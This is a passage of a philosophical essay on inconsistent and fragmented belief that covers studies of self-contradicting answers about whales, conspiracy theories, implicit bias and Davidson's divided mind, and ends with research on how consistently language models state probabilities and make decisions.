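She would probably correct herself if someone drew the triangle for her, but that wouldn't show whether she had held inconsistent beliefs. Lewis also changed his mind as soon as he put his beliefs together. Her behavior before she saw the drawing would be more informative. If she had planned her walks for years by taking each crossing to be a right angle, she was relying on three beliefs that she had never compared. If she gave the angles only because an experimenter asked for them, they may have been guesses that had never guided anything she did.

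## Contradictions about whales, mammals and hair

The beliefs that whales are mammals, that all mammals have hair and that whales have no hair can't all be true. Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, looked for people who hold sets of beliefs like this. They ran two studies, with 500 and 274 participants, and registered their predictions in advance. They knew of no earlier systematic demonstration that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time.

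They set three requirements for a true synchronic inconsistency. One person must give inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything new between them. The answers must plausibly express beliefs rather than guesses. The person must also acknowledge the inconsistency, because otherwise she may only have misread a question.

These requirements rule out many cases. Moar and Bower's participants may have been guessing the angles of their street corners. Sommer and Lombrozo raise the same objection to a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler, in which people gave different answers to the same question on different occasions. One question was what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and few people have any belief about that.

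### Dead and alive

The best-known evidence came from conspiracy theories. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012), in *Dead and Alive*, asked 137 students at a British university to rate theories about Princess Diana's death from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The more strongly students agreed that she had faked her death, the more they tended to agree that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between believing she had faked her death and believing rogue British agents had killed her was 0.15, which could be chance. In a second study, of 102 students, those who agreed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was dead before the American raid on his compound also tended to agree more strongly that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues attributed this pattern to a broader belief that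 the authorities are hiding something, which fits both theories.

But two ratings can rise together even if nobody accepts both theories. Suppose a hundred people rate two theories from 1 to 5.

| Number of people | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |

Nobody agrees with both statements, but the correlation over all hundred people is about 0.38 because 80 of them reject both. Among the other 20, the correlation is −1.

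Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, found that the real correlations arise in much this way. They asked 7,641 people about pairs of rival theories and whether they believed the official account. This table gives the average correlations across their four studies.

| Group | Correlation between rival theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who believed the official account | 0.43 |
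| People who rejected it | −0.13 |
| People who rejected it, in cases about whether someone was dead or alive | −0.25 |

If people who distrust the authorities tended to accept contradictory theories, belief in one theory should have correlated positively with belief in its rival among those who rejected the official account. Sometimes it did. In the second study, people who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely to think it wasn't happening if they also thought it was happening naturally (a correlation of 0.33). But only a few people believed two rival theories at once.

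The original numbers had already given some reason for doubt. Wood and colleagues reported that average agreement with the faked-death theory was only 1.52 out of 7. In the bin Laden study, they combined agreement with ratings of how plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering each theory was, and someone can reasonably think two incompatible theories are both worth considering. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, criticized the study well before van Prooijen and colleagues collected their data. But *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, a reanalysis of eight studies with 8,590 participants, disputes the methods behind the recent doubts and proposes a stricter definition of incompatible theories.

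Other research looks at people who explain one thing in two ways. Sommer and Lombrozo cite a 2008 study by Legare and Gelman, in which the same person might explain disease by both microbes and witchcraft. These explanations needn't conflict. She may think that microbes cause some illnesses and witches cause others, or that a witch exposed her neighbor to the microbe. She would contradict herself if she explained a single illness both ways and also said that one cause excludes the other.

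### The same questions in a different order

Sommer and Lombrozo wrote "triplets", sets of three questions about facts that many people know. Besides the whale triplet, they asked what month Congress certifies the presidential vote, what date rioters stormed the Capitol in 2021, and what official event was taking place there at the time. Someone who answers "December", "January 6" and "the certification of the vote" seems to contradict herself.

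In the first study, each participant answered one of four triplets of questions. About half got the questions in an "opaque" order, with the relevant facts last, and the rest got them in a "transparent" order, with those facts first.

| | Opaque order | Transparent order |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Do whales have hair? | Do all mammals have hair? |
| Second question | Are whales mammals? | Are whales mammals? |
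| Third question | Do all mammals have hair? | Do whales have hair? |
| Inconsistent answers, all triplets | 20.5% | 8% |
| Participants who later chose to revise | 23% | 10.7% |

Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted those who did as inconsistent. Afterward, they showed participants their three questions and answers together and asked if they wanted to change any. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to say yes. Of the 83 people who chose to revise, about 70 percent picked a question that was responsible for an inconsistency. They didn't have to give a new answer, so we don't know what their new answers would have been.

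Like Lewis's three claims about Princeton, these answers are unlikely to reflect a single coherent set of probabilities. If Maya is certain that whales are mammals, she can't coherently give both "whales have no hair" and "all mammals have hair" a probability above one half. If she were torn between the two claims, she could have said that she didn't know.

Maya probably didn't change her mind either, because, like the diner with the sea cucumber, she learned nothing new between her answers. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that their questions mostly reveal what people are disposed to think when asked, rather than beliefs they had in mind together. They still think the inconsistency is real, as it is on the dispositional reading of fragments.

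### Do all ducks lay eggs?

A participant's answers might also contradict each other even though her beliefs don't. Many people say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks. They probably take "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, and only notice that it could also mean every individual duck when someone mentions males.

The second study compared triplets like this with triplets like the one about whales. Participants answered one of each kind in the opaque order, then saw their answers together and could revise them. The researchers then asked them why they had or hadn't changed anything. Participants could say the problem lay in their answers or in how they had understood the questions, or they could write in another reason.

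| | Triplets like the whale one | Triplets like the duck one |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Inconsistent people who blamed their answers | 42% | 8% |
| Inconsistent people who blamed their reading of the questions | 56% | 87% |

People revised at similar rates in both cases, so a willingness to revise doesn't by itself reveal an inconsistent belief. The difference in what they blamed is better evidence, because people usually noticed when the wording had caused the trouble.

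Sommer and Lombrozo use these answers to estimate how many participants met all three requirements. About 60 of the 274 gave inconsistent answers to a triplet like the whale one, and about 25 of those blamed their answers for the inconsistency. Those 25 could include people who saw an inconsistency but left it alone because they didn't know what to do about it. About 22 of them, or 8 percent of the whole sample, also saw a need to revise.

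They call this figure highly conservative, and in some ways it is. Each person could be caught on only one such triplet, and some of the 56 percent who blamed their reading of the questions may have been excusing a real mistake. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* cites research by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird which found that people deal with inconsistencies by trying to explain how they arose. Saying that they understood the question differently is an easy way to do that.

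There are also errors in the other direction. On the duck-like triplets, 8 percent of inconsistent people blamed their answers when the wording was supposed to be at fault. If the same share of the 60 did so wrongly, about five of the 25 don't belong in that group. The whale-like triplets also have some ambiguity. "All mammals have hair" can be read as a rough rule with exceptions. States certify their presidential results before January, so "December" may be a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

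Even with some misclassified people, the study is better evidence for contradictory beliefs than the conspiracy research was. It can't show how common such beliefs are, because the researchers chose questions they expected would lead people to contradict themselves.

### Inconsistency as the default

Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer argued in 2023, according to Sommer and Lombrozo, that people's beliefs are inconsistent by default and that consistency, rather than inconsistency, needs explaining. In their view, people achieve consistency only among beliefs that are accessible in memory together. Most accounts of inconsistent belief instead treat consistency as normal and look for something that interferes with it, such as a wish to believe or a divided memory.

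Their main reason is that nobody could check all her beliefs against one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, of a person with just 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking them two at a time would be easy for a computer, since there are only 9,730 pairs. But any two of the whale beliefs are compatible, so that check would miss the conflict. There are 447,580 groups of three, and a conflict may need four beliefs or forty. A method sure to find every conflict is to go through all the ways in which the 140 beliefs could be true or false. There are 2¹⁴⁰ of these, a number with 43 digits, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (Quicker methods work for many sets of beliefs, but nobody knows one that is quick for all of them.)

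On this theory, Maya's beliefs about whales conflict because she has never had a reason to think of them together. Her mistake doesn't require bias, and she had nothing to gain from it. The theory also correctly predicts that the transparent order reduces inconsistent answers and that people want to revise their answers once they see all three.

However, people don't always resolve a contradiction when they notice it. *A Patchier Picture Still* describes Nishad, who wears a lucky charm although he also believes that objects can't bring luck. It cites the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who points out that people in such cases often keep both beliefs when confronted. Participants in some studies of reasoning did so even after the researchers had explained the problem, and so did some of Bortolotti's own students. People lose nothing by changing their minds about whale hair, so Sommer and Lombrozo's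 participants may have been unusually willing to give up a belief.

### Topics or single statements

Sommer and Lombrozo think their results are hard for fragmentation theories to explain. If each fragment covers a topic, whales, mammals and hair should all belong to one fragment, and people should have noticed the conflict. If each fragment holds only a single statement, fragmentation no longer explains anything, because saying that someone keeps statements in separate fragments just means that she hasn't put them together. They add that most fragmentation theories are too undeveloped to yield a definite prediction about the triplets.

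*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* poses a similar dilemma about people whose automatic reactions conflict with what they sincerely say. If beliefs are dispositions, calling the mind fragmented only restates the conflict. If beliefs are stored representations, the conflict arises from which ones a person can access, and fragments add nothing to the explanation.

A defender can reply that, on Egan's account, fragments divide information by purpose. One topic can serve many purposes, and a fragment doesn't have to be a topic or a single statement. Maya's access table might look like this:

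| Elicitation condition | Information Maya uses |
|---|---|
| She has to say what a whale is like | Whales are mammals with smooth, hairless skin |
| She has to say what mammals have in common | Whales are mammals, and all mammals have hair |

Both rows are about whales and mammals, so the division isn't by topic. Each row contains several beliefs, and "whales are mammals" appears in both, as "the lines are parallel" appeared in both of Lewis's pictures of Princeton. The table implies predictions that Sommer and Lombrozo didn't test. Maya should mention hair when someone asks her what a whale shares with a dog, but not when someone asks her to describe a whale's skin. If she never mentions hair in connection with whales, the second row is wrong.

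This seems a good answer to the dilemma, but the transparent order is a problem for it. People are asked the same question in that order, whether whales have hair, yet their answers are consistent more often. The condition therefore has to include what Maya has just been thinking about. Elga and Rayo allow this, since in their model each new thought puts the thinker in a new condition, but it brings back the question of how finely to divide conditions. It also makes a row of the table look very much like a list of what is accessible to her at that moment. On the dispositional reading, then, fragmentation and the accessibility theory hardly compete, because the table records which information she uses when, and the accessibility theory explains why this varies.

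The two do compete on the architectural reading. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can escape the dilemma because they divide memory into separate stores, largely by where people learned things. Maya may have learned about whales' skin at an aquarium and about mammals at school. Their theory also predicts that she will revise her beliefs when both stores are active. But nobody controlled where the participants had learned about whales, and the accessibility theory explains the same results without separate stores.

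Cherniak's own work suggests that a mind can be inconsistent by default and also have compartments. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, he argues that we can't judge how rational someone's actions are without a theory of how she manages her memory, and he counts dividing beliefs into compartments as part of that management. The compartments might then determine which inconsistencies last longest.

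To test whether people keep beliefs in separate stores, an experimenter could teach them several facts about whales in one room and several about mammals in another, then ask many questions that require both. If the stores are separate, facts from the same room should tend to become available together, so a reminder of one should help people recall the rest. If not, bringing one pair of conflicting facts together should resolve that conflict and leave the others unchanged.

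## Whether a divided mind still has beliefs

We can ask whether someone who contradicts herself about whales believes anything about them without settling whether people keep their facts about whales in separate stores. Interpretationists hold that a person has beliefs only if her behavior is largely coherent. According to the fragmentation defence, a divided person can meet this condition because each part of her is coherent on its own.

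1. If crediting someone with certain beliefs and desires predicts what she does better than any rival description, she has those beliefs and desires.
2. The person's behavior divides into parts, and within each part one consistent set of beliefs, together with her desires, predicts what she does.
3. An observer can tell beforehand, from her question, task or situation, which set will guide her.
4. So crediting her with several sets, each tied to its own situations, predicts her behavior better than crediting her with a single set or with none.
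5. So she has beliefs, although some of them contradict others.

Step 1 is interpretationism, and people who think belief depends on what is in someone's head will reject it or also ask for evidence about memory. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about a particular person, and the human cases support them unevenly.

| Case | Is each part coherent? | Does a known condition select it? | Does the person repair the contradiction on seeing it? | Is there evidence of separate storage? |
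|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis in Princeton | yes, by his own account | his location, but only in Egan's invented version | yes, immediately | no |
| Confused witness (invented) | yes | lineup or sketch | unknown | no |
| Fire commanders | probably | the label, in a light downhill wind | unknown | weak |
| People who learned a curve in halves | yes | the label | unknown | some |
| People who sorted by two rules | yes | the color | unknown, though some people switch rules after a hint | some, but one set of probabilities also fits |
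| Walkers in the wormhole maze | yes, path by path | the starting place | unknown, since almost nobody noticed | no, one graph could hold it all |
| People asked about whales | yes, answer by answer | partly, the order of the questions | often | no |
| Author of the preface | yes | a question about one claim or about the whole book | no, and she may be right not to | no |

The laboratory studies give the best evidence about what determines which part of a divided mind is active, because the experimenters chose the labels and colors. But they didn't show people their conflicting answers and ask what they thought of the conflict. From Lewis's case and the whale questions, we know that people wanted to change something once they saw the conflict, but we know much less about when they would have relied on each belief.

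Repair is not part of the defence, but it is useful evidence that there was a contradiction to begin with. A person who corrects herself is treating her two answers as incompatible. If she sees both and feels no need to change either, she may have understood the questions differently, or may think that back-burns really do follow their own rules.

### Does Juliet believe in racial equality?

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel imagines a white philosophy professor, Juliet, who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and well. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white or Asian student had made it, although her black students make such comments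 just as often. Her bias affects her grading, and when she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know this about herself. Sometimes she tries to compensate by reading black students' comments generously, which can turn into condescension.

Any one of these reactions is compatible with what Juliet says, since some students of every race are weak, but the overall pattern is not. A short access table describes that pattern.

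| Elicitation condition | Information Juliet uses |
|---|---|
| Someone asks her whether the races are equally intelligent | They are |
| She has to judge how bright a particular person is | Black people are less likely to be bright |

Both rows can apply at once. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Juliet is grading a black student's essay on racial equality. She agrees with its conclusion but gives the essay less credit than it deserves.

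Nobody doubts that Juliet has beliefs, such as those about her timetable, her colleagues and the research she has read. The fragmentation defence was meant to establish that she has beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent. Philosophers have given several answers to that question.

One answer is that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent and also believes they are not, a view Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes to Brie Gertler. Lewis's "some fragment" rule gives the same result. But, as with the two witnesses, "believes both" would equally describe a reversed Juliet who argues that the races differ in intelligence but treats everyone alike. To distinguish the two, we would have to add which belief shows up in argument and which in the classroom. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have added this, "believes both" only adds confusion.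 He also holds that nobody can fully believe a claim and its negation, because beliefs consist of dispositions and the dispositions for the two beliefs conflict. A defender of contradictory beliefs can reject that theory of belief but still has to distinguish Juliet from the reversed Juliet.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she affirms. Gendler attributes reactions like Juliet's to *aliefs*, automatic responses that, unlike beliefs, don't change with the evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often do respond to evidence. For example, after he starts parking in a new lot, he may turn the right way when he leaves his office without thinking about it. He also suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up the view that the races are equal if good evidence against it appeared. Juliet's bias also includes judgments that look a lot like beliefs,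 such as that an applicant isn't very capable.

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, worries instead that the reasons for adding a new kind of mental state would justify adding many more. He thinks familiar kinds of belief, including beliefs a person has never put into words, may explain the conflict well enough. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne also rejects the view that people like Juliet believe what they say, and argues that such conflicts force us to choose whether speech or action is essential to belief.

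Schwitzgebel holds that, generally speaking, Juliet is somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it. On his view, to believe something is to have enough of a cluster of dispositions to act, speak, feel and reason in certain ways. "Believes" is a vague word like "tall", and whether we should apply it in an in-between case depends on why we are asking. He gives the example of his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it, but he should tell a friend who needs to print a dissertation that it isn't. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, the fair answer is that she doesn't. Being in between differs from being half confident, because a person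 with a credence of 0.5 would hesitate in the debate and Juliet doesn't.

The most radical view is that the question of whether a divided person believes something has no answer, and that we should consult only the access table. Elga and Rayo don't go this far, since they still ascribe a belief when a person's table predicts enough of the behavior typical of that belief. The radical view would also rule out a useful comparison. Someone who shares Juliet's opinions but reacts unfairly only when she is exhausted comes closer to believing in equality than Juliet does, and Juliet could come closer herself by changing her habits. Schwitzgebel applies the point to his own life. He says that he values family over work, but he leaves home early, returns late and takes more pleasure in his growing prestige than in his son's successes at school. He concludes that he "kind of" believes that family matters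 more.

That seems the right answer about Juliet too, as long as we use the table to explain what kind. But a two-row table is too simple. Juliet reacts with visceral disgust to open racism, so not all her gut reactions are biased, and on some days she catches herself before the bias affects a grade. Elga and Rayo also admit that access tables may not suit some automatic behavior. In a case they take from Gendler, a traveler who has left her wallet at home borrows money from a friend, then reaches for the wallet to put the money away. The reach is probably just a habit. If all Juliet's reactions were like that, the second row of her table wouldn't describe a belief. But her reactions affect how she weighs evidence about students and applicants, which a habit like reaching for a wallet doesn't do.

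### Davidson's divided mind

Juliet falls short of her own standards, as does anyone who believes something against what they take to be the better evidence. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson argues that we can't explain such failures without dividing the mind. In an example he adapts from Freud, a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he realizes that the branch may stick out and hurt someone. He decides that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the time and trouble, but he goes back anyway.

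The man's reason for returning is to remove the danger, so we can understand what he does. But he also accepts the principle that he should do what he judges best overall, and his wish to move the branch makes him ignore it. The wish is a reason for moving the branch but not for ignoring the principle. Davidson concludes that irrationality of this kind involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

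One person's mental state commonly causes another person's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes you to want a closer look, but it isn't your reason for wanting one, and you may not even know about it. Davidson suggests that something similar happens within one person, and that we should therefore think of a mind as containing partly independent structures of beliefs and desires, each more consistent than the whole. These structures may overlap, and none of them has to be a little person with its own will.

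In *Deception and Division*, Davidson applies this to a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he isn't. The man never believes the single claim that he is both bald and not bald. Davidson thinks no behavior could justify attributing such an obvious contradiction to him, which amounts to rejecting adjunction between the parts of his mind. Unlike Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, the man's two beliefs interact. Because he believes he is bald, he chooses flattering views and lighting, which help him keep believing that he isn't.

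Davidson says that how divided a mind can be is "a matter of degree" and gives no limit, but his theory of interpretation suggests where to look for one. A belief's content depends partly on its connections with other beliefs, so we can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she also believes a good deal about ice, water and cold. Lewis's two fragments disagree about compass directions but agree about what streets and trains are, where Princeton is and how to walk from one place to another. If they disagreed about all of that, we would have no grounds for saying that both were about Nassau Street. The number of fragments therefore matters less than how much they have in common. A person with fifty fragments, each containing an odd belief about one street, could be easier to understand than someone with two that agreed on almost nothing.

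Ota (2005), in *How Are Irrational Beliefs Explained?*, objects that dividing the mind seems inconsistent with Davidson's view that beliefs depend on one another for their content. Davidson had seen the tension. An interpreter has to assume that people are mostly consistent, but dividing the mind allows them not to be. A divided mind is compatible with Davidson's view of content if the parts share most of their beliefs, but the objection would succeed against parts that were cut off from each other.

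The claim that irrationality requires parts is less certain. John Heil thought simpler explanations were available, and *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against him. Davidson draws the boundary of a part wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. By that definition, the man in the park has a divided mind once his wish overrides his principle, so calling him divided adds no information. This is close to Norby's complaint that talk of fragments only restates behavior. Davidson's argument seems stronger as an account of how an irrational person can still be intelligible than as evidence that minds have parts.

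### Who does the believing?

If each part of a divided mind is coherent but the whole isn't, perhaps only the parts have beliefs. Suppose Ana and Bo both answer a clinic's telephone under the name "Sam". Ana, who works mornings, thinks the clinic closes at five, while Bo, who works afternoons, thinks it closes at six. A regular caller who has never met them can predict what "Sam" will say from the time of day, and the answers within each shift are consistent. The steps of the defence seem to apply to Sam, but Sam doesn't exist, and the beliefs belong to Ana and Bo separately.

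The two shifts are not connected. If a caller tells Ana that the parking lot is flooded, Bo won't warn anyone about it in the afternoon unless somebody tells him too. The confused witness, by contrast, will turn up on Friday if she learns while working with the sketch artist that the lineup has moved to that day. If she decides to protect the perpetrator, she will mislead the police both with the sketch artist and at the lineup. Nearly everything she knows and wants is available to her on both occasions, though her two pictures of the man's face are an exception. The defence therefore also needs the premise that the parts share most of the person's other beliefs and desires, and most of what she learns.

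Schwitzgebel raises a related doubt about saying that "part of" Juliet believes something. The early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes, so a representation must be more widely integrated in the mind to count as a belief. He concludes that if two opposed representations are each only partly integrated, the person is probably in between believing and not believing. That seems right about Juliet, and it explains why the extra premise matters. The witness's picture of a bearded man counts toward a belief because she can combine it with her other knowledge, for instance to tell a friend that the man she picked out should have shaved.

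A split-brain patient, one of Elga and Rayo's examples of a divided mind, is a harder case. An experimenter shows him a chicken on the left side of his visual field and a shovel on the right. He says he saw a shovel, but when asked to hand over a toy like the thing he saw, he picks the chicken. As with Ana and Bo, what he learned from each picture seems to guide one kind of answer and not the other. But whether he answers by speaking or by picking a toy, he understands the request and knows what chickens and shovels are. He may therefore still be one person with many beliefs, even if he has no single belief about what was in the pictures.

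### Can any behavior be split into coherent parts?

Any list of answers, even a random one, will look coherent if we cut it into small enough pieces, because a single "yes" can't contradict itself. If the defence required only that each piece be coherent, a person who answered by tossing a coin would count as having beliefs.

Requiring an observer to know the condition beforehand rules this out. Suppose an experimenter asks Maya the same yes-or-no question twenty times, ten times with a red label and ten times with a green one. There are 1,048,576 possible lists of answers. An access table with a row for each occasion can fit all of them, so fitting her answers is no evidence for it. A table with one row for red and one for green fits only the four lists in which she always gives the same answer to the same color. If she answered by tossing a coin, the chance of producing one of those four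 would be 1 in 262,144.

However, the experimenter has to choose the colors before looking at the answers. If he can try a thousand other ways of dividing the questions into two groups of ten, the chance that at least one will fit a list of coin tosses rises to about 1 in 524. If he can also make the groups any size, he is certain to find a division that fits, because he can put every "yes" in one group and every "no" in the other. So the fire commanders and the people who learned curves are better evidence than a story someone tells afterward about which fragment must have been active.

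Passing this test isn't enough for belief, since a machine that printed "yes" on red paper and "no" on green would pass it. The person must also use the information differently when she wants different things, as the witness does when she decides to protect the perpetrator.

### Believing without being rational

Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that a divided person has beliefs, not that those beliefs are reasonable. Lai connects the two questions in his discussion of Anna, who believes every claim in her history book and also believes that at least one of them is false. He argues that Anna's rational beliefs are consistent whether or not her mind is divided. This contradicts the usual reading of the case, which is that beliefs can be reasonable one by one and inconsistent together.

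Suppose first that Anna's mind is divided. Her beliefs are still inconsistent, because they can't all be true, however she stores them. Lai says we have no reason to call them inconsistent, because the rule requiring consistent beliefs assumes a single system and so doesn't apply to Anna. But beliefs can be inconsistent even if no rule forbids it, just as people can drive very fast on a road with no speed limit. Lai's reasoning would also mean that Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were consistent as long as he kept them apart, and that he had no contradiction to discover when he put them together.

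Lai argues that if Anna had a single system and perfect recall, she would have no good reason to write the preface. If he wrote a book with only two claims and clearly remembered both and the grounds for each, it would be absurd for him to add that one was false. He thinks that worrying about evidence she has never come across would lead to skepticism, since she could then doubt that there was still furniture in a room she had just left.

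The length of the book seems to matter more than the author's memory. An author who is 99 percent sure of each of 200 independent claims should expect at least one mistake, but with only two such claims, the chance of a mistake is about 2 percent. Anna can therefore remember everything and write her preface without becoming skeptical of any single claim, including one about the furniture.

Anna is therefore a believer whether or not her mind is fragmented, and it may be reasonable for her to keep beliefs that can't all be true. The man in the park is also a believer, but he acts against his own judgment. In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, Davidson argues that someone can fall short of her own standards only if her thinking mostly follows them. Something without a mind, like the branch the man tripped over, can't be irrational. So a person's lapses don't count against her having a mind, as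 long as they are exceptions.

### When the defence works

The defence works when each part of a person's behavior is coherent enough that we can predict what she would do if her desires changed, when we can tell in advance what will trigger that part, and when the parts share most of her other beliefs, her desires and the new things she learns. Only the architectural reading also requires separate storage. The defence can still work if she notices the contradiction and doesn't correct it, as may be the case with Juliet.

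The confused witness meets these conditions because Elga and Rayo designed her that way. The fire commanders probably meet them for fires in a light downhill wind. The people who contradicted themselves about whales clearly had one shared stock of knowledge, but we can't yet say which belief each of them would rely on in a given situation.

A person can also fail the conditions on one subject while meeting them on others. If Maya points in a different direction each time someone asks her the way to the museum, and nobody can find a pattern in her answers, the defence gives us no reason to say that she believes the museum is in any particular direction. She may well believe that she is bad at directions, and she still believes that the museum exists and that it closes on Mondays.

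## Contradictory answers from language models

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, which it learns to do by training on a very large amount of text. Its context window holds all the text it can use as it writes, such as the user's question, any documents or instructions, and the reply so far.

Text in the context window does not carry over to a new conversation unless someone copies it there. The model still has what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterward. The program also picks each piece of text partly at random from those the model rates as likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program picks the most likely piece. Someone who asks the same question in two new conversations may therefore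 get two different answers.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from interpretationism and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

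Each case came with sixteen prompts, three asking how likely something was and thirteen asking for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent. The second offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. The third treated missing a sick patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who only wants the best average result should say yes to all three when the probability of disease is above 20 percent and no to all three when it is below.

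Smolin and Wilder assume that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one number, z, its degree of belief. Their formula for a yes-or-no prompt can be rearranged as

odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of the cutoff)ᵇ,

where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The cutoff is the degree of belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and b, which must be positive, controls how sharply the answer changes around it. Each prompt has its own cutoff and its own b, which stay the same for every patient. Only z differs between patients. This table uses a cutoff of 20 percent and two invented values of b.

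| Degree of belief (z) | Chance of "yes" if b is 3 | Chance of "yes" if b is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 83% | 57% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% |

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on new ones. They estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score was the fraction of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 by chance. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90 percent as well as all the other answers together.

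A model can score high and still contradict itself. Suppose it recommends screening patients when z is above 20 percent but takes the equivalent bet only when z is above 40 percent. For a patient at 30 percent, it will recommend screening but refuse the bet, even though the same z predicts both answers. Weaker models did show differences like this, often requiring a higher degree of belief before they would bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be aversion to risk. The differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

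The formula would fit the confused witness badly. Because b is positive, a stronger belief in the beard would have to make the witness more likely to choose a bearded face both at the lineup and with the artist. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two numbers instead of one, which would have improved the predictions if a model used one opinion of a patient to make decisions and another to state probabilities. The predictions hardly changed. This is good evidence against fragments in these tasks, but every prompt supplied the facts of the case, so the test shows how consistently a model uses information in the prompt and provides little evidence about what it can recall from training.

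### Branching a model after some reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and chance affects the reasoning too. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each subject without stating a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five separate times after each, which gave 750 answers per model in each subject.

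About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. For example, one piece might focus on a patient's age and another on the absence of diabetes. Smolin and Wilder also found that probabilities a model gave after the same reasoning as the decision usually predicted that decision better than probabilities it gave after different reasoning, though the latter still helped.

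Some contradictions therefore arise by chance, through the reasoning a model happens to produce before it answers. Nobody can predict that reasoning, but once it is in the context window, it makes some answers more likely than others, so someone who has read it can predict the answer better than someone who knows only the question. This also makes it less clear whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation with it.

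### Telling chance from a condition

To find out whether a model's answers depend on a condition, an experimenter has to ask the question repeatedly under each condition. For example, the experimenter could ask each of three models the same yes-or-no question ten times in each of two wordings.

| | "Yes" in the first wording | "Yes" in the second wording | Variation due to wording | Variation due to chance |
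|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 36% | 64% |
| Model C | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Each model answers yes ten times out of twenty, so a simple count of contradictions would not distinguish them. Model A's answers might as well be random, while model C resembles the people who used color to decide which rule to apply when sorting rectangles.

*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in models' accuracy in this way and adds a share for the difficulty of each question. An experimenter who runs each wording only once can't separate the effect of the wording from chance, so *Brittlebench* treats its figure for wording as an upper limit. Counting chance as an effect of wording can greatly inflate that effect. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), chance accounted for 11 percent of the variation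 in the answers' originality but 34 percent of the variation in their fluency, where the prompt accounted for only 4 percent. Variety may be welcome in creative tasks. When *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) put rephrased yes-or-no questions to models, strong ones gave nearly the same answer every time, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split.

Small inconsistencies can remain even in fairly capable models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether someone could profit from betting against a model's forecasts whatever happens. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that a share price will rise and a 45 percent chance that it won't, someone can sell it two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if they win. The seller collects $1.05 and pays out only $1. The model GPT-OSS-120B answered fourteen related questions about a stock 100 times. The sure profit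 averaged 0.2 percent of the money staked and reached 1 percent six times.

Rounding can't explain profits of that size, but chance differences between separate answers might. Chance is a poorer explanation for the results of Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, which found that earlier models' judgments broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled people's errors.

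### Invented peers with the wrong answer

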